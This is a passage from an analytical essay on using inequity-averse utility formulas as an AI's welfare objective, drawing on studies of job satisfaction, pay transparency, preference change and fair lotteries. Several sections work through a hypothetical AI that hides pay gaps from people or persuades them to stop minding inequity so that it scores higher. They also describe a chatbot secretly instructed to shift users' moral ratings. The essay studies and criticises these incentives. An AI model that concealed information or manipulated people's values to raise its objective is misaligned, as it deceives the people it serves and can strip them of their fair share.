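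*Paradox Lost* (Green, Heywood and colleagues, 2016) followed the same British survey until 2012. The table shows women's lead over men in satisfaction points, estimated from the answers with a statistical model.

| Year | Women's lead | Lead after accounting for job and personal characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 0.305 | 0.234 |
| 2008 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| 2012 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

Men's average satisfaction hardly changed over the period. Women's fell from about 5.7 on a seven-point scale to between 5.2 and 5.3, the same as men's. Women's jobs had not become worse, and the job and personal characteristics associated with satisfaction had improved for women relative to men, but women judged their jobs more harshly than before. An AI that used job satisfaction to measure welfare would have recorded a loss for women while their position at work was catching up with men's.

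Evidence from other countries is mixed. *The contented Australian female worker* (Dockery, 2023) found that, after accounting for differences between jobs and workers, Australian women's lead in job satisfaction shrank until about 2011 but then partly recovered. Changing preferences about working hours explain some of this. Of the international surveys Dockery reviews, one found that women were more satisfied than men in only 8 of 28 countries in 1997, and another found a significant difference in only 1 of 37 countries in 2015. In the United States, a Conference Board survey found women less satisfied than men for seven years in a row, starting in 2017, according to WorldatWork's *How Employers Can Address Women’s Growing Job Dissatisfaction*.

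A comparison of 32 European countries supports Clark's explanation more directly. In *Gender inequality and the gender-job satisfaction paradox in Europe*, Perugini and Vladisavljević (2019) found that women's lead in job satisfaction was smaller where women had grown up with more equality between the sexes. In typically male occupations, women were less satisfied than men. But higher education did not reduce women's lead, which conflicts with one of Clark's findings.

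Women's job satisfaction may have explanations other than lower expectations. Women may put more value on flexible hours or good relations with colleagues, and women who dislike their jobs may be more likely than men to stop working. *Household Decisions and the Gender Gap in Job Satisfaction* (2024) argues that couples may divide work so that the woman takes a more enjoyable but lower-paid job, even if both partners have the same preferences and expectations. Her satisfaction would then reflect a real advantage of the job.

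These studies do not measure α. A woman can be satisfied with her job overall and still object strongly to earning less than a man who does the same work. But the British and European results make it likely that satisfaction depends partly on what people have learned to expect, so an AI cannot safely take high satisfaction as evidence of fair treatment.

### Correcting for adaptation or accepting it

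One reply is to count the preferences people would have if they were better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that few people think well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, though several authors defend refined versions of the view. One such refinement, Harsanyi's correction for false beliefs, would help someone who accepts lower pay because she wrongly believes she produces less.

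The correction helps less in Jayamma's case, because she already knew that the men earned more for lighter work. The designer would have to ask what she would mind if she had grown up without such a difference. But different upbringings might produce different values of α. Suppose Ben would have an α of 1.5 if he had grown up expecting equal treatment. Giving the item to Ann would then score −8 and giving it to Ben would score −3, so Ben would get it. If he had grown up expecting to receive less, his α might stay at 0.2 and Ann would get the item. To decide which upbringing to use, the designer needs a view about what Ben should have been able to expect, which is already a view about fairness.

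A more modest correction relies on people's own judgement of how their preferences arose. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that people's own appraisal can distinguish these from the rest. For example, a runner whose career ends in injury may learn to enjoy walking and be glad that her preferences changed. If Ben learned that he had stopped minding because he had always lost, he might disown his indifference, and the AI could then disregard it. But he might endorse his indifference if his expectations are low enough.

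The other reply is to accept that people who are content have not been wronged. On this view, it is disrespectful to tell Jayamma that she is worse off than she thinks, and an AI that overrides people's judgements of their own lives could do a lot of damage. These are strong reasons not to force changes on people who don't want them, but much weaker reasons to give them less in the first place. Ben may not object to losing the item, but he would still like to have it, so giving it to him would not override any of his wishes.

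Accepting contentment at face value also makes a person's claim depend on how long the unfairness has lasted. If Ben's α falls by a tenth every year, the same treatment lowers the score less each year. An advocate who finds that unacceptable must accept that unfairness can harm Ben whether or not he minds it, and the original proposal does not count that kind of harm.

### Hiding the gap instead of closing it

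Ben might care a lot about being behind but not know that he is. If utility is felt experience, a gap that nobody knows about does not reduce it. The table shows how option A, which gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, scores with Fehr and Schmidt's average parameters. Option B, which gives them 4 each, scores 8.

| Who knows about the gap | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Score of option A |
|---|---|---|---|
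| Both | 6.85 | −8.5 | −1.65 |
| Only Ben | 10 | −8.5 | 1.5 |
| Only Ann | 6.85 | 0 | 6.85 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the AI can hide the gap from both of them, it chooses option A. Hiding the gap scores as well as dividing the 10 equally, and better than closing the gap whenever closing it reduces the total payoff. The AI could hide the gap without lying, by never telling anyone what other people received. It might choose A even if there were some risk of discovery. If Ann and Ben would both find out with probability p, the expected score is 10 − 11.65p, which is higher than 8 as long as p is below about 17 percent. Anger at the secrecy would lower that threshold.

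In 2001, Norway put its tax records online, so that anyone could easily look up anyone else's income. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, Perez-Truglia (2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare how strongly well-being was related to income before and after the change. He also compared people with more and less access to the internet, and used Germany, which had no such change, as a check. Greater transparency increased the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 percent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 percent.

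The difference in happiness between richer and poorer people can widen without total happiness falling. The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts that both groups become less happy when they learn of the inequality, and that poorer people lose more if α is larger than β. But the difference would also widen if richer people enjoyed learning that they were ahead. If they gained as much as poorer people lost, total happiness would stay the same, and an AI that counted only that total would have no reason to hide the records.

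The second study is an experiment. In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper launched a website where anyone could look up the pay of California's public employees. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed all the staff a few days later. The email raised use of the website from about 19 percent to almost 50 percent. At the one campus where the researchers asked, 87 percent of the new users had looked up colleagues in their own department.

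Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email had three effects:

- Satisfaction with pay and work fell by a tenth of a standard deviation.
- The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about 20 percent.
- The share who were both dissatisfied and very likely to look for a new job rose by 5.2 points, or about 40 percent.

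These figures are averages over everyone who received the email, including the many who never used the website, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. People who earned more than the median showed no significant change. At one campus, some staff received a similar email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay. That email had no clear effect on lower earners, so the mention of inequality does not explain the results.

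Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, though those who had received the email and those who hadn't were similar in age, pay and length of service. The satisfaction measure also included a question about whether pay was set fairly, so the fall partly reflects a changed opinion rather than a worse feeling. People's rank in their department predicted their reaction better than the size of the pay gap did, which does not fit the Fehr-Schmidt formula well.

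The California results give an AI that adds up feelings a clearer reason for secrecy than the Norwegian results do, because lower earners in California lost satisfaction and higher earners gained none. Card and colleagues conclude that employers likewise have a strong incentive to keep pay secret. About a third of American companies had contracts that forbade employees to discuss their pay. But learning about a gap does not always hurt. Card and colleagues cite a Dutch study which found that people were no less happy when their neighbours won the lottery.

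Secrecy can also cost people money, and an AI that looks far enough ahead would count that loss. An underpaid worker who learns what colleagues earn can ask for a raise or leave. Card and colleagues found some signs that the lowest-paid staff who received the email were more likely to leave over the next two to three years, but the estimate was imprecise. They add that disclosure might eventually change how employers set pay. These are good reasons for the AI to disclose a pay gap that people can act on. If Ben has no other employer and no power to bargain, learning about the gap only makes him feel worse, so the argument for secrecy is strongest when he is least able to protect himself.

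### Preferences about gaps nobody sees

Secrecy has no such advantage if utility is the satisfaction of preferences. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines satisfaction so that it does not depend on what the person knows or feels. Option A therefore scores −1.65 in every row of the table, and the AI chooses option B.

This reading implies that Ben's utility can fall by 8.5 units without any difference in how his life feels to him. Many people accept this in some cases. For example, a woman whose husband secretly betrays her seems worse off even if she never finds out. It is harder to accept when the gap is between Ben and a stranger he has never heard of. If Ben dislikes being behind anyone at all, every richer person in the world lowers his utility, and the AI has to count all of those losses.

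It also makes α harder to measure. Surveys like those in Norway and California detect a gap's effect only after people learn of the gap, so the AI could not use them to find out how much a hidden gap matters to Ben. It would have to infer this from his choices in other situations or ask him to rank outcomes he may never experience.

The preference reading protects Ben when he would object if he knew, but it doesn't help Jayamma. She knew about the difference in pay and had no preference against it. If her α is zero and the men feel no guilt, the penalty is zero on either reading of utility.

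## The incentive to reduce people's aversion instead of the inequity

Jayamma stopped objecting to lower pay though no one had tried to change her mind. An AI that maximizes the sum of inequity-averse utilities may have a reason to cause such a change on purpose. It can raise that sum by narrowing the gap between Ann and Ben or by getting them to mind the gap less, and the second is sometimes easier.

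### Why weaker aversion never lowers the best score

Let P be Ann and Ben's total payoff, D the gap between them, and s the sum of Ann's β and Ben's α, when Ann is the one ahead. Their total welfare is then

W = P − s · D

The same formula works for a larger group of n people who all have the same α and β, if D is the sum of the gaps within all pairs, divided by n − 1.

Suppose the AI has found the best option when s is 0.8, and s then falls to 0.5. If the AI keeps that option, P and D stay the same and the penalty s · D shrinks, or stays at zero if there is no gap. The best attainable score is therefore at least as high as before, and another option may raise it further. Because D is never negative, the same is true for any fall in s, so an AI that can lower s without otherwise reducing its score never does worse by lowering it.

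Option A scores 10 − 10s, so it scores higher than B once s falls below 0.2. The table shows the best score the AI can reach in three situations. The last is the medical treatment that works only for Ann.

| s | Options A and B | A, B and an equal split of 10 | Treatment for Ann or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.165 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

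When the choice is between A and B, lowering s from 1.165 to 0.2 gains nothing, because the AI chooses B throughout. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0 gains 2, because B's total is 2 lower than A's. The AI would therefore put up to 2 units of effort into removing Ann and Ben's aversion completely, but none into a campaign that only halved it. If the AI can give Ann and Ben 5 each, equality no longer lowers the total, so the incentive disappears. In the treatment case, helping Ann always leaves a gap, so once s is below 1, every further reduction raises the score.

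This assumes that s cannot fall below zero. If the AI could make Ann enjoy being ahead, so that s became −0.3, option A would score 13, more than an equal split of 10. The AI would then have an incentive to change her aversion even when splitting equally doesn't reduce the total.

Repeated decisions make persuasion more attractive. If the AI faces the choice between A and B every week for two years, removing the aversion at the start is worth 208 units instead of 2.

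### If equality gives pleasure

In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, inequality causes a loss and equality leaves utility equal to payoff. Someone who cares a great deal about equality is therefore exactly as well off at 4 each as someone who does not care at all. No experiment on people's choices has established this, and none could. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben take pleasure in every unit by which the gap falls short of 10. Total welfare is then

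W = P + s · (10 − D)

For any fixed s, this adds the same amount, 10s, to every option. Ann and Ben make the same choices as before, and the AI still prefers A when s is below 0.2 and B when it is above. But B now scores 8 + 10s, so the AI can raise the score by making Ann and Ben care more about equality.

The two formulas differ only in their zero point, the gap at which caring about inequality neither raises nor lowers welfare. The table shows the highest possible score for three zero points.

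| Gap at the zero point | Option A | Option B | Best score at s = 0 | At s = 0.2 | At s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 − 10s | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 − 5s | 8 + 5s | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 + 10s | 10 | 10 | 18 |

With a zero point of 5, an AI that starts at an s of 0.2 gains by either raising or lowering people's s. Designers set a zero point even if they never think about it, and their choice determines the direction in which the AI gains by pushing people's values.

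Stuart Armstrong's *Heroin model*, an online post about AI systems that learn human preferences, led to a debate about the same ambiguity. Armstrong imagines an AI that can force heroin on someone or leave them alone. The AI assumes that people are rational and that their preferences are a fixed fact for it to discover. It starts out believing that heroin is bad for people, so it does nothing. Then it learns that people who have had heroin seek it desperately and that everyone else mildly avoids it. The only preference it considers that fits this evidence is a strong liking for heroin if someone forces it on you and a mild dislike otherwise. The AI concludes that forcing heroin on people leads to higher utility, so it forces it on them.

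A commenter replied that the behaviour does not support that conclusion. If we subtract 1,000 from the addict's utility in every outcome, the addict makes the same choices, but the AI now has a strong reason to leave people alone. The commenter also asked why desperate seeking should be evidence of high reward with the drug rather than misery without it. Armstrong agreed that the AI needs some way to put the two utilities on a common scale, but still thought it would give people whichever preferences were easiest to satisfy. The commenter's point also applies to Ben. If he gives up money to secure an equal split, he may be enjoying equality or escaping the pain of inequality, and we can't tell which from his choice.

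The philosopher John Broome had already identified the general error. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, gives the example of a drinker whose past whisky makes whisky more valuable to them today, relative to bread. Let past whisky be v, today's whisky w and today's bread b. The drinker's utility could be

v · w + b

or, dividing by v,

w + b/v

Both formulas imply the same choices between whisky and bread. If w is 3 and b is 4, increasing v from 2 to 4 raises utility from 10 to 16 under the first formula but lowers it from 5 to 4 under the second. Neither result shows whether the extra drinking was good for the drinker, because v affects the drinker's preferences and is not one of the things the formulas rank.

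In the welfare formula, s has the same role as v. Ben's choices show how he ranks divisions of money when s is 0.8 and when s is 0, but no choice among divisions shows which of the two states of mind is better for him. Broome accepts that we can compare how well off different people are, but he concludes that the comparison has to rest on something other than preferences.

A designer who takes utility to be felt experience could give equal shares to people who care strongly about equality and people who do not, and see which group is happier. This test is not available to a designer who takes utility to be preference satisfaction, and the AI's incentive to change people then depends on a convention.

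### Judging an AI that can change preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this incentive in a general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of an AI agent, actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, which covers whatever affects that person's evaluations and which the AI's actions can also change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so a single action can receive several different scores.

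In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man conspiracy theories. At first he scores this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores it at +100. An AI that adds up his scores as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it does better by converting him if the interaction lasts at least three steps.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether such influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for an example in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes the nudges at first but is glad of them once she has more energy. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy theories, although the two cases are mathematically identical. Similarly, a fall in Ben's α from 0.85 to 0 could mean that he has got over a petty rivalry or that someone has talked him out of a justified complaint.

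The researchers compare eight ways of defining what the AI should maximize.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock the person in, and can still reward influence |
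| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Cannot improve on how the person would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
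| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires the AI to do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any that another matches by all of those standards and beats by at least one. None of the eight objectives both avoids unwanted influence and leaves the AI reliably useful. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that maximize clicks come close to real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human feedback comes close to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, so flattery can raise the rating.

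Judging outcomes by people's initial preferences protects Ben if he minds the gap at the start. Suppose s starts at 1.165 and the AI can reduce it to 0. Option A scores −1.65 by Ann and Ben's initial preferences, even if they later stop minding the gap, so the AI chooses B and has no reason to persuade them to stop minding it.

The result is worse if Ann and Ben start with an s of 0. The AI then gives Ann 10 and Ben 0 every time. If Ben begins to object and his complaints would force a change to option B, that change would lose 2 units per decision by the initial standard, so the AI gains by talking him out of his objection. Using initial preferences can even give the AI a reason to change people who do care about inequity. Suppose that making Ann and Ben more competitive would lead them to produce 12 units instead of 8, which the AI would still divide equally. By their original preferences,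 this outcome scores 12 rather than 8, so the AI would make them competitive, and they would no longer value having equal shares.

If the AI judges outcomes by people's later preferences, it has a direct reason to persuade them to care less about inequity. Once s is 0, option A scores 10, and Ann and Ben look back on the change without regret. If the AI instead scores each round by their preferences at the time and adds up the scores, whether persuasion raises the total depends on the number of rounds. Suppose persuading them takes up the first round and lowers its score from 8 to 2, while every later round scores 10 instead of 8. The totals with and without persuasion are then equal after four rounds, and persuasion gives the higher total from the fifth round onward.

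Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. An AI that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will influence people if the influence is permanent and the average score afterward is higher than any the AI could reach without it. Shortening the horizon helps only when the influence works slowly. The result also assumes that scores from different states of mind belong on one scale, an assumption that Broome's example undermines.

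### Evidence that aversion to inequity can change

The incentive matters only if an AI can change how much people mind inequity. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. In the study, 200 Americans responded to offers in the ultimatum game, some of which gave them much more than the proposer. Each participant then decided on behalf of another player, the Teacher, and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. Some Teachers rejected only offers that gave them less than the proposer, while others also rejected offers that gave them more. Afterwards the participants played for themselves again.

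Participants whose Teacher disliked being ahead became more likely to reject offers that put them ahead. Their rejection rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70 percent, and by 15 points more for offers of 90 percent. They also came to rate these offers as less fair, by about one point on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, the researchers withheld the Teacher's views on the most extreme offers, but rejections of a 90 percent share still rose by 12 points more than in the comparison group. The participants seemed to have inferred a general attitude from the examples. A statistical model in which they gradually estimated the Teacher's envy and guilt fitted their decisions best.

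It is less clear that their β had risen. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a person offered 90 cents while the proposer keeps 10 would reject the offer only if β were above 1.125, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is always below 1. Participants may instead have learned a rule about which offers to reject. The study also had no group with a neutral Teacher, so part of the difference could come from participants who learned from their Teacher to accept being ahead. That would be the kind of reduction in aversion that a welfarist AI might seek. The researchers also measured the change right after the lesson, with small sums.

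Evidence on upbringing is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues review research showing that children dislike being behind from about age 4 but don't dislike being ahead until about 8, and that many adults never dislike being ahead. This fits the idea that people learn to feel guilty about being ahead, though it could also be that children become able to reason more abstractly. Schools do try to teach children to care about fairness. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that democratic theory treats developing values such as fairness and tolerance as a core responsibility of institutions, so deliberately shaping these preferences is neither new nor always objectionable.

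Adults' views also respond to events. Yamamura and Ohtake (2026), in *The Widening Gap in Tax Attitudes*, asked what tax rate Japanese people would accept to reduce inequality. Support was high before the COVID-19 pandemic, whether or not people trusted the government. During the pandemic it fell and came to depend on that trust, especially among people with high incomes. Some of them may have minded inequality as much as ever and only doubted that the government would spend the money well.

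Chatbots can change moral judgements too, at least in small experiments. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed neutral matters, which suggests they had not noticed its influence.

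The chatbot always argued against the participant's starting position, so part of the shift in ratings could be the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the middle. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out with further analyses. The neutral chatbot condition is a weak check for this drift because the researchers averaged its high and low ratings together, so drifts in opposite directions would largely cancel.

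*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a shorter-lived effect. People who used a language model as a thinking partner shifted their priorities toward personal concerns, even though the model did not name any values or argue for a position. The shift was about as large as those from deliberate attempts to change values, but it had receded by the next task. It could still affect people's answers if the AI asked them about fair shares during the same conversation.

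Trials on political questions are closer to the subject of income distribution, though they still do not test it directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), language models argued about housing and zoning, trying to lower strong supporters' enthusiasm for denser housing and to win over its opponents. Brief training in how AI works helped people resist. None of these studies measured α or β before and after an AI tried to change them. Together they make it likely that an AI could shift people's judgements about fairness somewhat, but they do not show that it could bring s from 0.8 to below 0.2.

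### When calming envy is a benefit

Some economists would welcome the possibility. Kiesling's *Whitman And Wilkinson On Changing Preferences* discusses an argument by Will Wilkinson that builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase. When one person's activity harms another, Coase's approach is to ask which of them could avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Wilkinson applies this to people who suffer because others have higher status. The lowest-cost remedy may be for the envious person to stop being envious, in which case a utilitarian has no reason to restrain the successful. Glen Whitman extends the idea to people living near an airport, who might learn to enjoy the sight and sound of planes. Kiesling agrees with both but doubts that economists can do much with the idea, since their models usually take preferences as fixed.

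The argument is strong in the treatment case. If Ben stops minding that Ann is ahead, she gets her treatment, he loses no payoff, and he no longer suffers. Many people would be glad to lose a feeling that hurts them and helps nobody. At an s of 1.165, if the AI refuses to calm Ben, it withholds Ann's treatment.

In the choice between A and B, calming Ben alone does not change the outcome if Ann feels an average amount of guilt, because her guilt is enough for the AI to still choose B. But if the AI removes her guilt as well, it switches to A and Ben loses 4 units. The AI gave Ben a share because of their aversion, and it removes that aversion in order to give everything to Ann. Whitman's airport example has the same weakness. Residents who learn to like the noise also lose their claim to quieter planes or compensation, and a rule of always choosing the cheapest remedy puts the burden on whoever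 is easiest to persuade.

So it matters whether reducing people's aversion leaves any of them with a smaller payoff. The sum of utilities does not reflect this difference. It rises by 2 when Ann and Ben both stop minding inequity and Ben loses his 4 units, and it also rises when Ben gets over a grudge that did him no good.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to measure Ann's and Ben's preferences once and use those measurements from then on. This protects Ben in the choice between A and B, but in the treatment case the AI would keep withholding Ann's treatment after Ben had sincerely stopped minding. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes alignment methods that target a fixed set of values, because they cannot follow changes in people or society. An AI that kept using British women's expectations of work from 1991 would have missed what they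 came to expect afterwards.

A more flexible remedy lets preferences change but does not reward the AI for changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with political beliefs. They would train the AI only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. The AI would therefore score a plan using the preferences people would have had if it had taken some default action instead.

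Suppose s would have stayed at 1.165 under the default action. A plan to persuade Ann and Ben and then choose option A scores −1.65, however well the persuasion works. If Ben would have got over his envy anyway, the AI uses the lower value of s and Ann gets her treatment. This approach is better than freezing preferences, but the AI needs a reliable model of how people would have changed without its influence, and experiments alone cannot provide that model for effects that build up over several steps.

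Even without the incentive, the AI could also change people by accident. If it chose option A for other reasons, Ben might get used to having less. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others influence them in many directions. The drift toward personal concerns in *Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests that a conversation can change people's values without anyone intending it, though the drift did not last.

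A designer can instead subtract a penalty for every change the AI causes in people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested this on simulated users. The table shows how the recommendations scored on three standards.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
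| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system satisfied users mainly by the standards it had given them. Adding the penalty made users somewhat less satisfied by those standards but served them much better by the other two.

For Ann and Ben, the right penalty is hard to find. Removing an s of 1.165 gains 2 units in one decision, so a penalty of about 1.72 per unit of change is enough to prevent it, as long as s cannot fall below zero. Over 100 decisions the gain is 200, so the penalty has to be about 172 per unit. A penalty that large would also discourage the AI from telling Ben a relevant truth, such as that Ann had done most of the work, if hearing it would reduce his α.

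ParetoUD is stricter still. By the standards of a person with an s of 1.165, treating Ann is worse than doing nothing, so the AI would leave her untreated even if Ben no longer minded. Kanwal and Tran consider ParetoUD too conservative for this kind of reason. They accept that AI systems will influence people, and they propose limits on how. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that people do not reject what happened when they judge it by the preferences they end up with. But if the AI has brought s to 0, Ann and Ben will endorse option A. The limit could rule out a change that people come to regret, but not one that also removes their grounds for regret. Kanwal and Tran want separate protection against manipulation, which is needed in cases like this one.

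*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, faces the same difficulty. Its criteria count a change of values as genuine learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents them. These signs are sensible, but people may also report them after skilful persuasion. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls for more evidence as an AI's power over preferences grows, including disclosure, a way to reverse the change, and measures of well-being that do not depend on the altered preferences. Such a measure would help here, because Ben's payoff falls from 4 to 0 however he feels about it.

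Asking people in advance which preferences they want to have avoids relying on the altered preferences. In the treatment case, Ben might wish to be rid of his envy, yet he might refuse to stop objecting to option A. If the AI must first explain what he would lose by changing and get his agreement, it can help him with his envy but has to leave his objection to option A alone. Carroll and colleagues concede that their framework can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting people evaluate the move from one set of preferences to another.

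But consent protects only the person who gives it. Suppose Ben's α is 0 and Ann's β is 0.3, so only her guilt leads the AI to choose option B. Ann may gladly agree to let the AI remove that guilt, and the AI would then switch to option A. Ben would lose 4 units without having been asked. He could be given a veto over changes to Ann's conscience, but that would give him power over her thoughts. The designer could instead guarantee Ben a share that does not depend on how guilty Ann feels, but that would be a separate principle of fairness.

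## Fair chances and fair procedures

A guaranteed share cannot protect Ben when there is only one item and it is indivisible. Suppose Ann and Ben have equally strong claims to an item worth 10 to either of them. Both have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.3, close to the averages in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. Whoever gets the item has a utility of 7 and the other person has −5, for a sum of 2. The AI could give the item to Ann, give it to Ben or toss a coin. All three options score 2, because the sum is the same whoever gets the item. Most people would call the coin toss fairer, but the AI has no reason to choose it.

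### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) against Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. In Harsanyi's theorem, the planner ranks gambles by expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), trace the problem to State Dominance, a principle that every such planner obeys. Under this principle, two options are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands. A planner who does not mind whether Ann or Ben has the item must therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the item to either of them outright.

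Changing the welfare function does not distinguish the three options. One person ends up with 7 and the other with −5 under each, so a rule that puts the worst-off person first also rates the options equally. Raising α and β lowers all three scores by the same amount.

If Ann and Ben differ in their aversion to inequity, the AI would not toss a coin. In the earlier case, where Ann had an α of 1 and Ben had 0.2, the sum was 5 if Ann got the item and −3 if Ben did. A coin toss has an expected sum of 1, so the AI would give the item to Ann.

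### Tossing again

One repair is to evaluate the options *ex ante*, before the outcome of any toss is known, by applying the Fehr-Schmidt formula to people's expected payoffs. A toss gives Ann and Ben an expected payoff of 5 each. Because there is no gap between them, the toss scores 10, while giving the item to either of them outright still scores 2.

The difficulty comes after the toss. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagines a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is equally happy for either child to have it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. An AI that looks only at the remaining chances would toss again. Once Ann has won, giving her the item scores 2 and a new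 toss scores 10. The same is true after every later toss, so nobody ever gets the item.

Machina answers that Benjamin has already had his chance, and that it still counts after he loses. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, describe this as resolute choice, in which a person keeps judging each step as part of the whole plan. Bradley and Stefánsson explain what goes wrong if the AI instead tosses again only when Ann wins. Her overall chance is then one quarter and Ben's is three quarters, so their expected payoffs are 2.5 and 7.5, and the plan scores 6, compared with 10 for accepting the first result. This argument does not cover an AI that would toss again whoever won, because the chances would stay equal. But if each toss reduces welfare even slightly, that AI has a reason to stop after one.

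Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a planner who is tempted to ignore the result of the toss. Suppose the AI can give the item to Cara, for whom it is worth 10, or toss a coin between Ann and Ben, which reduces its value to 9.9. Judged by expected payoffs, the toss scores 5.94 and giving the item to Cara scores 2. But once Ann has won, giving her the item scores only 1.98, so an AI that only looks ahead would give it to Cara instead. If Ann and Ben can foresee this, they know the toss gives neither a real chance. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that having a chance is itself a benefit, and that a planner who values it will not destroy it by going back on the result. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that an organization can also commit people to a fair process. A designer could do the same by making the result of the toss binding on the AI.

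People's preferences may not be resolute. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants most commonly chose the option that was fair *ex ante* when asked beforehand, then switched to the one that was fair *ex post*, in its results, when asked afterwards. To test whether this was a lapse, the researchers looked at people's advance plans and their demand for ways to commit themselves. The most common attitude was a stable preference for applying simple rules of fairness. If people sincerely want to apply a rule afresh at each stage, an AI that adopts their preferences may face the mother's problem too.

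### Valuing both chances and results

Expected payoffs also leave out something that the original formula captured. Suppose one toss decides whether Ann and Ben both get 10 or both get nothing. Each has an expected payoff of 5, just as in a toss for a single item, but nobody ends up behind. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two ways of judging a gamble:

V = δ · U(expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) · (expected value of U)

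U is the Fehr-Schmidt utility, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to equal chances rather than equal results. The table shows the sum of Ann's and Ben's values for each of three options.

| | Results only (δ = 0) | Both (δ = 0.5) | Chances only (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the item to Ann | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss for one item | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Toss for both or neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |

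Only the middle column places the toss for one item above giving it to Ann and below a toss that gives Ann and Ben the same outcome. But the mixture does not solve Benjamin's puzzle. If the AI ignores past chances, it still prefers a new toss, which scores 6, to giving Ann the item she has won, which scores 2.

Saito's main interest is in people who have something to gain themselves. A man finds a ticket to the Super Bowl and can go secretly or toss a coin with his brother, who is equally keen. If his α is larger than his β, he offers the toss only when

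δ ≥ (1 + α − β)/(α + β)

With an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, δ must be at least 0.875. If β is below 0.5, the required δ is above 1, so he keeps the ticket however much he values equal chances. Ann and Ben, with a β of 0.3, would therefore never offer each other a toss for an item they already held. An AI that observed only such choices could not tell whether they cared about fair chances.

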